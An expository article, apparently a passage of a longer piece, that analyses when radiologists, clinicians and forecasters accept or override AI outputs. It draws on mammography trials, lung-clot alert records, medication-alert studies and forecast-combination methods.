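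| What the radiologist knows | Final accuracy if she is right on 75% of every group | Final accuracy if she is right on only 55% of the 160 hardest children's scans |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rate | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Rates for adults and children | 93.4% | 90.2% |
| Confidence for each scan | 94.2% | 91.0% |

In the first column, the domain rates provide most of the benefit because most of the scans she should take over are children's. In the second column, the scans that are hard for the software are also hard for her, as in the census experiment, and every level of detail is worth much less. Before paying for more detailed information about the AI, a hospital should find out whether its radiologists do any better than the software on the cases that are hard for the AI.

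Giving the overseer only the AI's overall accuracy rate is reasonable when the AI is better than she is on nearly all cases. She should then accept its outputs by default, and more detail mainly gives her more opportunities for harmful overrides. The overall rate is also the easiest to estimate and the hardest to misread. It is not enough when the AI's accuracy varies a lot and she could do better than the AI on its weak cases, as the pilots apparently could.

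Domain-level rates are best for identifying weaknesses that a model's own confidence doesn't reflect, and for making decisions before the model produces an output. An overseer can learn a few of these rates in advance, which helps when she doesn't have time to study a new score for every case.

Item-level confidence helps most when a model's accuracy varies within each domain and the overseer has evidence the model lacks. It is also the riskiest kind of reliability information, because a badly calibrated score can lead her to accept outputs she should override. If nobody has checked the scores on local cases, a rough domain accuracy rate is safer, even though the scores look more precise.

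The hospital can combine per-domain and per-item information by correcting the software's confidence in any domain where it has been too high or too low, then displaying a single probability for each output. The radiologist then doesn't have to combine several figures herself and risk counting a domain's difficulty twice. If the data support only a coarse distinction, three levels may be enough, as the fact-checking experiment suggests. The overall and per-domain rates are better kept for training radiologists and deciding where to use the software, so that they don't distract from the score on the screen. The experiments support parts of this design, but none compared a domain-corrected score with an overall rate or an uncorrected score.

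## Records of overrides in hospitals and screening programmes

Researchers running an experiment usually know the right answer to every case, but hospitals often learn it only for the cases that somebody followed up. If radiologists dismiss an AI's flag on a mammogram, the woman normally has no further tests, and nobody finds out at the time whether she had cancer. Records from deployed systems can therefore show how often professionals override an AI, but are much less useful for judging how often professionals should.

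### Who flagged the mammogram in a Swedish trial

In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which ran at a Stockholm hospital from April 2021 to June 2022, two radiologists and an AI system read each mammogram without seeing one another's answers. If any of the three flagged it, a panel of two radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. The panel could see the AI's score and its outline of any suspicious area.

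In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues examined mammograms from 54,991 women and sorted the flagged ones by who had flagged them. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 5 |
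| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% | 283 |

Panels recalled women flagged only by a radiologist about three times as often as women flagged only by the AI, yet about twice as many cancers were found per 1,000 flags in the AI group. The two groups had only 28 cancers between them, so the difference in cancers found could be due to chance (p is about 0.06).

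The rows with two flags are more convincing. When all three readers flagged a mammogram, the yield was 283 cancers per 1,000. It was 97 when one radiologist disagreed with the other two readers, and 14 when the AI disagreed with both radiologists. The AI's all-clear was apparently much stronger evidence against cancer than a radiologist's, but panels recalled more of the women cleared by the AI than of those cleared by a radiologist. Missing outcomes are unlikely to explain the gap between 97 and 14. For the two yields to be equal, 19% of the 269 dismissed women in the third row would have needed to have cancer, compared with 2.5% of those the panels recalled.

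Panels had good reason to be wary of a flag from the AI alone. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023), the trial's main report, found cancer in 246 of the 3,162 women whom the AI flagged, or 7.8%. Among flagged women whose mammograms two radiologists had cleared, about 1% had cancer. The researchers think that knowing two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious made panels more likely to dismiss these flags. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes another possible explanation from the later paper, that these mammograms contained signs that were less obvious to a radiologist.

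The radiologists had attended a workshop on what the AI's scores and markings meant, then trained on the job. The main report mentions no accuracy figure given to them. Such a figure might have made little difference. In the reader study *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists who had read a summary of the AI's performance still dismissed 13 of its correct findings.

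### Why the cancer rate among recalled women can mislead

A panel that treated every flag alike could produce both the 22% and the 3.4%, so these figures don't show that panels held the AI to a stricter standard. Suppose a panel recalls every woman whose risk of cancer is above 2%. Of 1,000 flags from the AI alone, 50 carry a risk of 22% and the others 0.1%. Of 1,000 flags from a lone radiologist, 140 carry a risk of 3.4% and the others 0.1%. The panel would recall 5% of the first group and 14% of the second, much as in the trial, and every decision would be correct.

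The cancer rate among recalled women reflects the cases the panel found most worrying. Whether the panel dismissed too many flags depends on the cancer risk among the women it sent home, particularly those it nearly recalled.

Still, the trial's figures put a rough limit on that risk if panels recalled only women whose chance of cancer was above some fixed level. Of the women they recalled after both radiologists had flagged them and the AI had cleared them, 2.5% had cancer, so that level can't have been higher than about 2.5%. The 1,800 flags from the AI alone that panels dismissed should then contain at most about 45 cancers, and the 388 dismissed flags from the AI and one radiologist at most about 10. If follow-up finds many more, panels probably did demand stronger evidence when the AI was involved. The limit is rough because the 2.5% is based on only nine cancers.

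The same problem affects any accuracy rate that a hospital calculates from its own records. A hospital could truthfully report that 22% of the recalled women whom only the AI had flagged had cancer. A radiologist who took this as the chance that the next such flag is right would expect about 415 cancers among the 1,886 flags, but the trial found 19. The 1% figure, which is 19 out of 1,886, is too low because it counts every dismissed woman as healthy. The true predictive value lies between the two figures, probably much closer to 1%.

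Two other programmes followed up flags that only the AI had raised. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the GEMINI study in north-east Scotland, where reviewers looked again at mammograms that the AI had flagged but routine reading had not recalled. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a German screening unit where an AI was added to the usual two radiologists. The German row shows the results for all three readers minus those for the two radiologists.

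| Programme | Flags from the AI alone | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | 1,886 | 4.6% | 19 | 10 |
| GEMINI, Scotland | 1,345 | 4.1% | 11 | 8 |
| Third-reader study, Germany | 861 | 17.3% | 10 | 12 |

The German panels recalled almost four times the share of these flags that the Swedish panels did, but found only slightly more cancers per 1,000. This suggests that the Swedish panels didn't dismiss many cancers that further tests would have found. The evidence is weak because the programmes used different software and the counts are small.

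The Scottish reviewers also recorded why they dismissed flags. In 53.6% of the dismissals, earlier mammograms showed no notable change, and in 30.2% the area the AI had marked looked benign. An unchanged earlier mammogram is the sort of additional evidence that can justify an override. However, four of the 11 extra cancers were in women whose mammograms had already gone through arbitration after routine reading, before the AI's flag brought them back for review.

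### Warnings after a first reading in Germany

Germany's PRAIM study gives a clearer record of overrides because radiologists made a first assessment before they saw a warning. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used the AI. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the AI showed a warning and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist could reject the warning, or accept it and change the assessment, which sent the case to a consensus conference.

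Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077, a switch fraction of 48%, compared with 20% in the prostate-scan experiment described earlier. The accepted warnings led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so at least 9% of all the warnings were right. The warnings covered only the mammograms that the AI rated most suspicious, which partly explains why they were right so much more often than the Swedish flags.

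Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were right. If they were right as often as the accepted ones, radiologists dismissed about 219 cancers. If the women had only the average risk in the programme, about 0.6%, they dismissed about 7. Even in the first case, 81% of the rejections would have been correct, but that wouldn't make rejecting the warnings a good policy, because accepting one leads only to a discussion among colleagues. If missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary discussion, radiologists should reject a warning only when the risk is below 2%. The rejected warnings as a whole would meet that standard only if no more than about 23 of them were right.

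Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be slightly too strong, since a second radiologist also read each mammogram and could have flagged some of the cancers without the warning. They also compared the two groups, adjusting for differences between radiologists and in the AI's predictions, and estimated one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 1.7.

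The software also tagged 154,891 mammograms in the AI group as normal. Radiologists sent 8,032 of these (5.2%) to a conference anyway, which led to 1,905 recalls and the detection of 20 cancers. That is about 95 recalls for each cancer found, compared with fewer than three when radiologists accepted a warning. Not all 8,032 were overrides, because the second radiologist often worked without the AI and couldn't see the tag. A rule against sending mammograms tagged normal to a conference would have spared nearly 1,900 healthy women a recall, but it would have left 20 women with cancer undiagnosed for the time being.

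Radiologists chose which mammograms to read with the AI. Some used the AI's viewer for those tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI's viewer lacked a zoom function they liked. The 48% therefore covers only warnings on mammograms they chose to read with the AI, and they might have reacted differently to warnings on the others.

All the radiologists were trained on what the tags and warnings meant, but Eisemann and colleagues don't report that anyone told them how often either was right. A single figure would have been hard to keep current, as the manufacturer updated the AI models three times during the study. Radiologists seem to have considered the warnings rather than just dismissing them, as the median reading time was 99 seconds for mammograms with a warning and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor a warning.

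### What happened to women whose flags were dismissed

With old mammograms, researchers can look up what happened to every woman, including those whom nobody recalled. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) did this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* for 45,602 women from two London centres, with 39 months of follow-up. They replaced the second human reader with an AI system from Google. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated the cases as they would in normal screening, although their decisions no longer affected anyone's care.

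The paper's percentages imply that, when the readers were a human and the AI, arbitration dismissed about 3,860 false alarms and 117 correct flags, meaning flags on women who had cancer or developed it within the follow-up period. About 2.9% of the dismissed flags were therefore correct, compared with about 2.3% when both readers were human. Arbitration also dismissed a larger share of the correct flags when the AI was involved, about 25% (117 of 473) compared with about 14% (56 of 403) with two human readers. Similar numbers of correct flags remained (356 and 347) because the AI had helped to raise more of them.

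The AI had flagged 93 of the 117 women. The original screening had found cancer in 13 of them. Another 28 were diagnosed between screening rounds, and 52 at the next round, about three years later. Some of those 52 may have had no detectable cancer when the AI flagged them.

The AI can also correctly flag a woman who has cancer but mark the wrong area. Warren and colleagues could check the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of them the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who looked at the marked area and saw nothing wrong was correct about that area, and a recall that concentrated on it might also have missed the cancer. Counting all 93 dismissals as bad overrides would therefore be unfair to the arbitrators. The dismissals look more like missed opportunities for the 24 women in whom the AI had marked only the cancer and the 20 in whom it had marked the cancer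 along with other areas.

Dismissed cases also limit what radiologists can learn from experience. They find out within weeks whether the AI was right about a case they recalled, but may not find out for years, if ever, about one they dismissed. A radiologist who distrusts the AI too much will therefore see little evidence of that mistake, while one who recalls too many women will regularly see false alarms.

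### Flags and all-clears for lung clots

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans that a large US hospital system took to check for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The hospitals introduced an AI between 2019 and 2022, and its output is available for 53,880 of the scans. Radiologists rejected about 30% of its flags in the first year and about 12% by the second. They overrode only 2% to 3% of its all-clears throughout.

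Even if radiologists trusted the AI's flags and all-clears equally, its predictive values would produce a large gap in how often they override each, which may look like greater distrust of the flags. The paper gives a diagnosis rate of 10.2%, which can stand in for prevalence. The rate was 10.1% before the AI was introduced, so the AI probably doesn't distort it much. The paper also cites a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86%, pooled from published studies of such software.

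| | Share of scans flagged | Flags that are wrong | All-clears that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled sensitivity and specificity | 21.5% | 58% | 1.6% |
| Pooled sensitivity, with specificity set to match the flags in this hospital system | 10.7% | 16% | 1.4% |
| Share that radiologists overrode | | 30%, later 12% | 2–3% |

This software flagged only 10.7% of scans, so the first row can't describe it. If its sensitivity is 88%, its specificity must be about 98%, as in the second row. Flags would then be wrong about 11 times as often as all-clears. Across all the scans, radiologists rejected 16% of flags and 1.8% of all-clears. They therefore rejected flags about nine times as often as all-clears, which is close to what well-informed radiologists would do.

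The estimate depends on the sensitivity, which nobody measured in these hospitals. The share of flags that are wrong would be 28% if the sensitivity were 75%, and 9% if it were 95%.

If 16% of flags were wrong in the first year, at least 14 of the 30 rejections per 100 flags were of correct ones. By the second year, the 12 rejections could all have been of wrong flags, or all of correct ones. The paper reports that more than 30% of patients with an untreated clot die, compared with fewer than 10% of treated patients. Radiologists should therefore probably accept some flags that are more likely wrong than right, which would keep the rejection rate below the share of wrong flags.

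The same arithmetic applies to individual radiologists. If 16% of flags are wrong, a radiologist who rejects more than 32% of them rejects more right flags than wrong ones. Some radiologists rejected half, even after five years, while others accepted nearly all. A few of these extremes are probably due to chance, since a quarter of the radiologists had received 31 alerts or fewer.

These figures also don't measure how often the AI changed a radiologist's mind. Unlike PRAIM, this system didn't record the radiologist's first answer, so a radiologist who diagnosed a flagged clot might have found it anyway. Radiologists typically moved the cursor over the AI's preview image in only about a third of alerts. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe the display as an orange alert with a preview and a heat map, and don't mention that it showed an accuracy figure.

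### Learning or complacency

The fall in the override rate from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists learned which flags to trust, or that they stopped checking. To compare these explanations, suppose that 840 of 1,000 flags are right and 160 are wrong, and that in the first year radiologists reject 150 of each. They handle 840 flags correctly, accepting 690 right ones and rejecting 150 wrong ones.

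If they learn, they might reject 120 wrong flags and no right ones in the second year, and handle 960 correctly. If they question fewer flags without becoming more selective, they would reject 60 wrong flags and 60 right ones, and still handle 840 correctly. But they would accept 100 wrong flags, up from 10 in the first year, so far more patients would be treated for clots they don't have. The rejection rate would be 12% in both cases.

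Other things changed as well. Four of the eight hospital sites introduced the AI more than a year after the first sites, so the later averages cover a different mix of sites. The manufacturer improved the display, and each radiologist read, on average, nearly twice as many of these scans per month once the AI was in use. Fear of liability may also have made radiologists more reluctant to reject a flag.

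Follow-up scans give some information, but only 3.8% of the 35,896 patients in this analysis had one within 30 days. Among those whose AI flag the radiologist had rejected on the first scan, the AI and the radiologist both found a clot on the second scan in 30.8% of cases, and neither did in 65.4%. These percentages fit a group of just 26 patients. Doctors presumably ordered another scan for patients who still had worrying symptoms, so the 30.8% is probably higher than the share among all rejected flags.

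The reverse comparison is even harder to interpret. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot against the AI's all-clear, neither the AI nor the radiologist found a clot in 54% of the follow-up scans. That could mean the overrides were wrong, but treatment may also have dissolved some of the clots in the meantime. Even when the AI and the radiologist had both found a clot at first, they both found one again in only 36% of follow-up scans. The follow-up readings also came from the same software and from radiologists at the same hospitals, so they weren't an independent check.

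Death rates are also inconclusive. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe them as roughly unchanged, but 30-day mortality rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, more than chance would explain. The later period included the COVID-19 pandemic, and a larger share of scans came from emergency departments, so the rise may be unrelated to the AI.

### Medication alerts

Doctors and pharmacists override alerts about prescriptions far more often than radiologists override flags. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites override rates above 90%, and warns that frequent false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also miss the alerts that matter. It also cites evidence that systems that issue such alerts have reduced medication errors among hospital inpatients by as much as 81%, so a system can evidently be useful even if people override most of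 its alerts.

A 90% override rate may be appropriate when few alerts matter. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 alerts warn of a real danger to the patient and clinicians override 900. The 100 alerts they accepted might include all 50 or none of them. The override rate is 90% either way, so reviewers can only find out which happened by examining the individual cases.

Such a review must first define a correct alert. Two drugs may interact in general but still be safe for a particular patient at a particular dose. Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, therefore assessed whether alerts at a German university hospital had appropriate content and whether they were relevant to the patient. An alert with appropriate content but no relevance to the patient is accurate, but overriding it may still be the right decision.

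*Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* lists low clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistencies between drug databases among the reasons people override up to 90% of interaction alerts. It also notes that many of these alerts recommend monitoring the patient or changing the dose. If a doctor keeps the prescription and orders a blood test, a computer may record an override even though the doctor followed the alert's advice.

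The clinician may also know something that the alert leaves out. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* concerns alerts that use a patient's genetic profile to warn about common painkillers. Overrides became more likely with each additional alert, but many alerts appeared on repeat prescriptions, and prior use of the drug strongly influenced the decision. If a patient has taken a painkiller for months without trouble, the doctor has some evidence against the warning, although a harm that builds up slowly could still occur. As with the lung clots, either fatigue or good judgement could produce this pattern.

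### Follow-up that would show whether overrides were right

The most useful missing information is what happened to the people whose flags or warnings were dismissed. Dembrower and colleagues plan a 23-month follow-up of the Swedish women, Eisemann and colleagues plan one of two to three years, and de Vries and colleagues intend to monitor cancers that appear between screening rounds. It would help to know how soon each cancer appeared and whether it was where the AI had marked. A cancer in the marked area six months later is strong evidence that the override was wrong, while one in the other breast after three years is hardly any evidence of that.

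Waiting is also a problem because software that a hospital tested three years ago may no longer be in use. A faster method is to give further tests to a random sample of dismissed cases. Suppose the Swedish hospital had recalled 300 of the 1,800 women it dismissed after only the AI flagged them. If 2.5% of them had cancer, the tests would find 7 or 8 cases, and if 0.5% did, 1 or 2. Treating four or more cases as a sign of the higher rate would be wrong only about 6% of the time, whichever rate was true. Each cancer in the sample would represent about six among all the dismissed women. However, nearly all of the 300 would be healthy, so the hospital would need to weigh their worry and inconvenience against what it learned.

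Hospitals could also compare radiologists who accept different shares of the AI's flags. If scans are assigned at random, the patients of a radiologist who accepts nearly every flag should resemble those of one who rejects half. Any difference in the patients' later health would then show whether the additional acceptances helped. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan an analysis of this kind. It would have to account for other differences between the radiologists, such as how well they read scans without the AI.

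Besides the radiologist's first answer, a hospital should also record the software version and any accuracy figure the radiologist had received. There is no report of radiologists receiving such a figure in any of the three main systems here, so the records can't show whether stating one would have changed the overrides. A hospital could test this by introducing the figure at randomly chosen sites first and following up a sample of dismissed cases at all sites. It could then see whether people overrode the AI less often and whether they chose better cases to override.

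## Forecasting: evidence from pooled forecasts and track records

Unlike radiologists who dismiss a flag, forecasters normally learn who was right, so they can compare an AI's record with their own on the same questions. They can also average their own forecast with the AI's instead of choosing one, giving more weight to whichever source has been more accurate.

### Weighting forecasts by past errors

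Suppose a radiology department wants to know how many scans will arrive tomorrow. An AI model forecasts 120 and the manager forecasts 130. Neither has been too high or too low on average, but the AI's typical error (its standard deviation) has been 6 scans and the manager's 8. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace one way of combining such forecasts to Bates and Granger, who in 1969 proposed the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error. With two forecasts, the AI's weight is

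$$w=\frac{\sigma_H^2-\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_H}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_H^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_H}$$

and the manager's is $1-w$. Here $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_H$ are the typical errors of the AI and the human, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors.

If the errors are independent, the AI's forecast gets a weight of 64/100, and the combined forecast is 123.6, with a typical error of 4.8 scans. That error is smaller than either source's alone. A manager who had to pick one forecast should always pick the AI's, but averaging also uses her own, less accurate forecast.

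Her contribution shrinks as the errors become more correlated.

| Correlation between errors | AI's weight | Combined forecast | Typical error with the best weights | Typical error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 123.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 122.3 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 120.0 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.53 | 114.7 | 5.7 | 6.8 |

At a correlation of 0.75, the manager's forecast adds nothing. Above that, it gets a negative weight, and the combined forecast falls below both originals. This makes sense because a manager who repeats and exaggerates the AI's errors will usually forecast higher than the AI when the AI is itself too high. But a negative weight would need a long and stable record to justify it.

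Even ordinary weights are hard to estimate from short records. Wang and colleagues report that simple averages are hard to beat. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equally weighted combination came third on yearly data. Smith and Wallis's explanation, described in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), is that estimating the weights introduces error, which can outweigh the benefit when the best weights are nearly equal. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), an estimated weight is often further from the true optimum than an equal weight.

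If the errors in the two scan forecasts are independent, equal weights make the typical error only 0.2 scans larger than the best weights would. The manager would need about 10 days of results before weights estimated from them did better on average than equal weights. If the typical errors were 6 and 6.5 instead of 6 and 8, she would need about 150 days. Correlations between errors are even harder to estimate. In the large comparisons that Wang and colleagues review, weights that ignored correlations did better than weights that included them.

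An equal-weight average of two forecasts is less accurate than the better forecast alone when the other is much worse. If the human's and the AI's errors are independent, the average is less accurate than the AI alone once the human's typical error is more than about 1.7 times the AI's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold falls to 1.3 times.

### Averaging probabilities

For a yes-or-no question, the two forecasts are probabilities. One option is to average them directly. Another is to average their log-odds:

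$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=w\log\frac{p_A}{1-p_A}+(1-w)\log\frac{p_H}{1-p_H}$$

Suppose an AI gives an event a 90% chance and a forecaster gives it 60%, and that on past questions the best scores came from giving the AI two-thirds of the weight. The odds are 9 and 1.5, so averaging the log-odds with these weights gives combined odds of $9^{2/3}\times1.5^{1/3}=4.95$, or 83%, while averaging the probabilities directly gives 80%. The methods differ most when one forecast is extreme. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), averaging the log-odds of 0.1% and 50% equally gives about 3%, whereas the direct average is 25%. A source that gives forecasts of 0.1% too readily can therefore make the combined forecast much worse under log-odds averaging.

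*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that if everyone starts from the same prior probability, the log-odds average is the belief of someone whose evidence is as strong as the average of the sources' evidence. Averaging is right if the AI and the forecaster have read the same news but interpreted it differently. If their evidence is independent, it should add up, as the likelihood ratios did for the radiologist. Starting from even odds, forecasts of 90% and 60% then combine to odds of 13.5 to 1, or 93%.

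Forecasters often deal with this by extremising, which means moving the pooled probability further from 50%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that, under its model, when forecasters have different amounts of information, their pooled forecast needs extremising more often than not, though extremising doesn't always help.

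Pushing a pooled forecast away from 50% can move it in the wrong direction when the event is rare. Suppose a condition has a prevalence of 5%, and an AI and a doctor each put a patient's risk at 20% on independent evidence. Both estimates are above the prevalence, so together they raise the risk further, to 54%. Doubling the average log-odds, which would be correct if the prevalence were 50%, lowers it to 6%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) argues that a pooling method should take the prior probability into account.

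### Adjusting a statistical forecast

In many companies, a program forecasts demand and a planner then changes the number. This is the closest that forecasting comes to an override. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues studied more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009). In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were optimistic about sales.

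The size of a change probably matters because it reflects the planner's reason for making it. A planner who has heard about a promotion has a reason to make a large change, whereas a planner who moves a forecast from 1,000 to 1,020 may be reacting to noise. Telling planners to make bigger changes would therefore probably not help, since it would not give them better reasons for those changes.

Even a well-informed planner can adjust a forecast too much. If the promotion will add $m$ units on average and she adds $d$, the expected squared error changes by $d(d-2m)$, so her adjustment helps only if it is less than twice the right size. If the promotion will add 120 units on average and she adds 300, she makes the forecast worse. Averaging her figure with the program's would cut the adjustment to 150, which would improve on the program's forecast. A company that keeps both numbers can average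 them without asking its planners to change their habits.

People may also respond badly to a program's track record. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let some participants watch an algorithm make forecasts, then asked everyone whether to tie their payment to the algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. Their 2018 follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing only small adjustments could therefore increase reliance without losing much accuracy, but it would also block the large, informed changes that helped the supply-chain companies most.

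### Taking advice or asking a second person

Doctors and moderators often have to give yes-or-no answers, which can't be averaged. They can still combine independent judgements by voting, for example by having a second person break ties between the first person and the AI. Berger and colleagues give formulas for comparing this tie-breaker procedure with ordinary AI advice.

Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy and $c$ the accuracy of each person, and suppose all errors are independent. The tie-breaker procedure is right with probability

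$$ac+c^2(1-a)+(1-c)ac$$

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with her, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it.

With advice, the first person settles the disagreement herself. Let $h$ be the share of correct advice she adopts after disagreeing with it, and $f$ the share of wrong advice she adopts. Her accuracy is

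$$ac+c(1-a)(1-f)+(1-c)a\,h$$

Subtracting one from the other shows that advice wins when

$$(1-c)\,a\,(h-c)+c\,(1-a)\,(1-f-c)>0$$

The last bracket in each term compares how she handles the disagreement with how a second person would. Advice is certain to be the better option if she adopts correct advice, and rejects wrong advice, more often than the second person would get the case right.

If the two people and the AI are each right 80% of the time, the tie-breaker procedure is right 89.6% of the time. To match that by taking the AI's advice, a person who adopts 80% of the correct advice must also reject 80% of the wrong advice. Few people can tell the two apart that well. Across Berger and colleagues' datasets, people rejected 80% of wrong advice but adopted only 34% of the correct advice they had disagreed with.

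When the AI is much more accurate than people, the human tie-breaker limits the procedure's accuracy. On the hotel reviews described earlier, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. The formula gives the tie-breaker procedure about 69%. Someone with no ability to spot the AI's errors would beat that by adopting its answer in slightly more than half of their disagreements. When people are right 90% of the time and the AI 70%, treating the AI's answer as advice beats the tie-breaker procedure only if people are sceptical of the AI and also good at recognising the rare cases where it corrects them.

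Berger and colleagues' model correctly predicted which procedure would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons. Advice did better in three of the 16 comparisons in which people saw explanations or other extra information, all of them on hotel reviews.

Tie-breakers did better than people who received the AI's advice because they accepted the AI's answer more often. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, tie-breakers sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who received its advice. They also sided with it more often when it was wrong. However, the AI disagreed with the first person and was right in 21% of all cases, while it disagreed and was wrong in 13%, so the extra correct answers outnumbered the extra mistakes.

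Tie-breakers correctly resolved disagreements in about 21% of all cases, and these averages suggest that accepting the AI's answer in every disagreement would have done as well without a second person. Whether the extra person is worth paying for depends on the task. A tie-breaker is most worthwhile where people and AI are similarly accurate, as on the book reviews (88% and 84%).

When the first reader was weak, the procedure was 17 percentage points more accurate than advice with a strong tie-breaker, but 1 point less accurate with a weak one. A hospital could therefore let junior doctors read first and reserve its best diagnosticians for disagreements.

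Berger and colleagues simulated these teams by combining answers that people had given separately. Real tie-breakers might behave differently if they knew that a case was disputed and who had given each answer. The Swedish screening panels had this information. A hospital that wants an independent vote would need to mix disputed cases with ordinary ones and hide the earlier answers from the tie-breaker.

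The tie-breaker procedure seems to keep its advantage even when people are told the AI's record. In one of the skin-cancer datasets, dermatologists saw the AI's sensitivity and specificity beside its diagnosis, and the procedure still did better than they did with the AI's advice.

### Letting the AI's confidence decide who answers

A second human is unnecessary if the AI can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI rater searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate, repeating the process 50 times per sentence. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave the most common answer.

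The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy. The gain over the AI alone is small because human answers replaced the AI's on only 15% of the sentences. It is also slightly overstated because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, although a range of other cutoffs also beat the AI alone.

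They then showed raters different parts of the AI's work on the sentences it was unsure about. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Seeing only search results and quotations from web pages, without a verdict, raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did no detectable harm where it was wrong. Using majority votes from raters who saw this evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Overseers can apparently make better use of the evidence an AI finds than of its conclusions.

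After more practice, the accuracy of individual raters without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and evidence no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences. Showing the verdict, reasoning and confidence now made raters less accurate. Dividing the work by confidence still helped, with 90.3% accuracy overall.

Two studies from 2026 found much less benefit on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the same kind of division reached 69.3% accuracy, against 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the AI was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

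In Shi and colleagues' study, always choosing correctly between the human and AI answers would have given 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet alone. Yet the selection methods they tested averaged 0.3 points below the better single source, even when the researchers used the test results to pick the best rule for each setting. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 73% of the time. Correcting the confidence scores across all tasks together improved overall calibration but left errors of 14 to 18 percentage points within individual tasks.

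In DeepMind's fact-checking task, the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated, and people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences where the AI was unsure. Both conditions were favourable, and an overseer can check for them on a sample of resolved cases before adopting such a system.

### How fast a track record ages

All these methods use past accuracy to decide whom to trust, which is a problem when one party improves quickly. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of leading AI bots on questions about real events. Its head-to-head score depends on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a team that leads by 20 points gave the actual outcome about 1.22 times the probability the other team did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the scores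 so far.

| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 | Yes |
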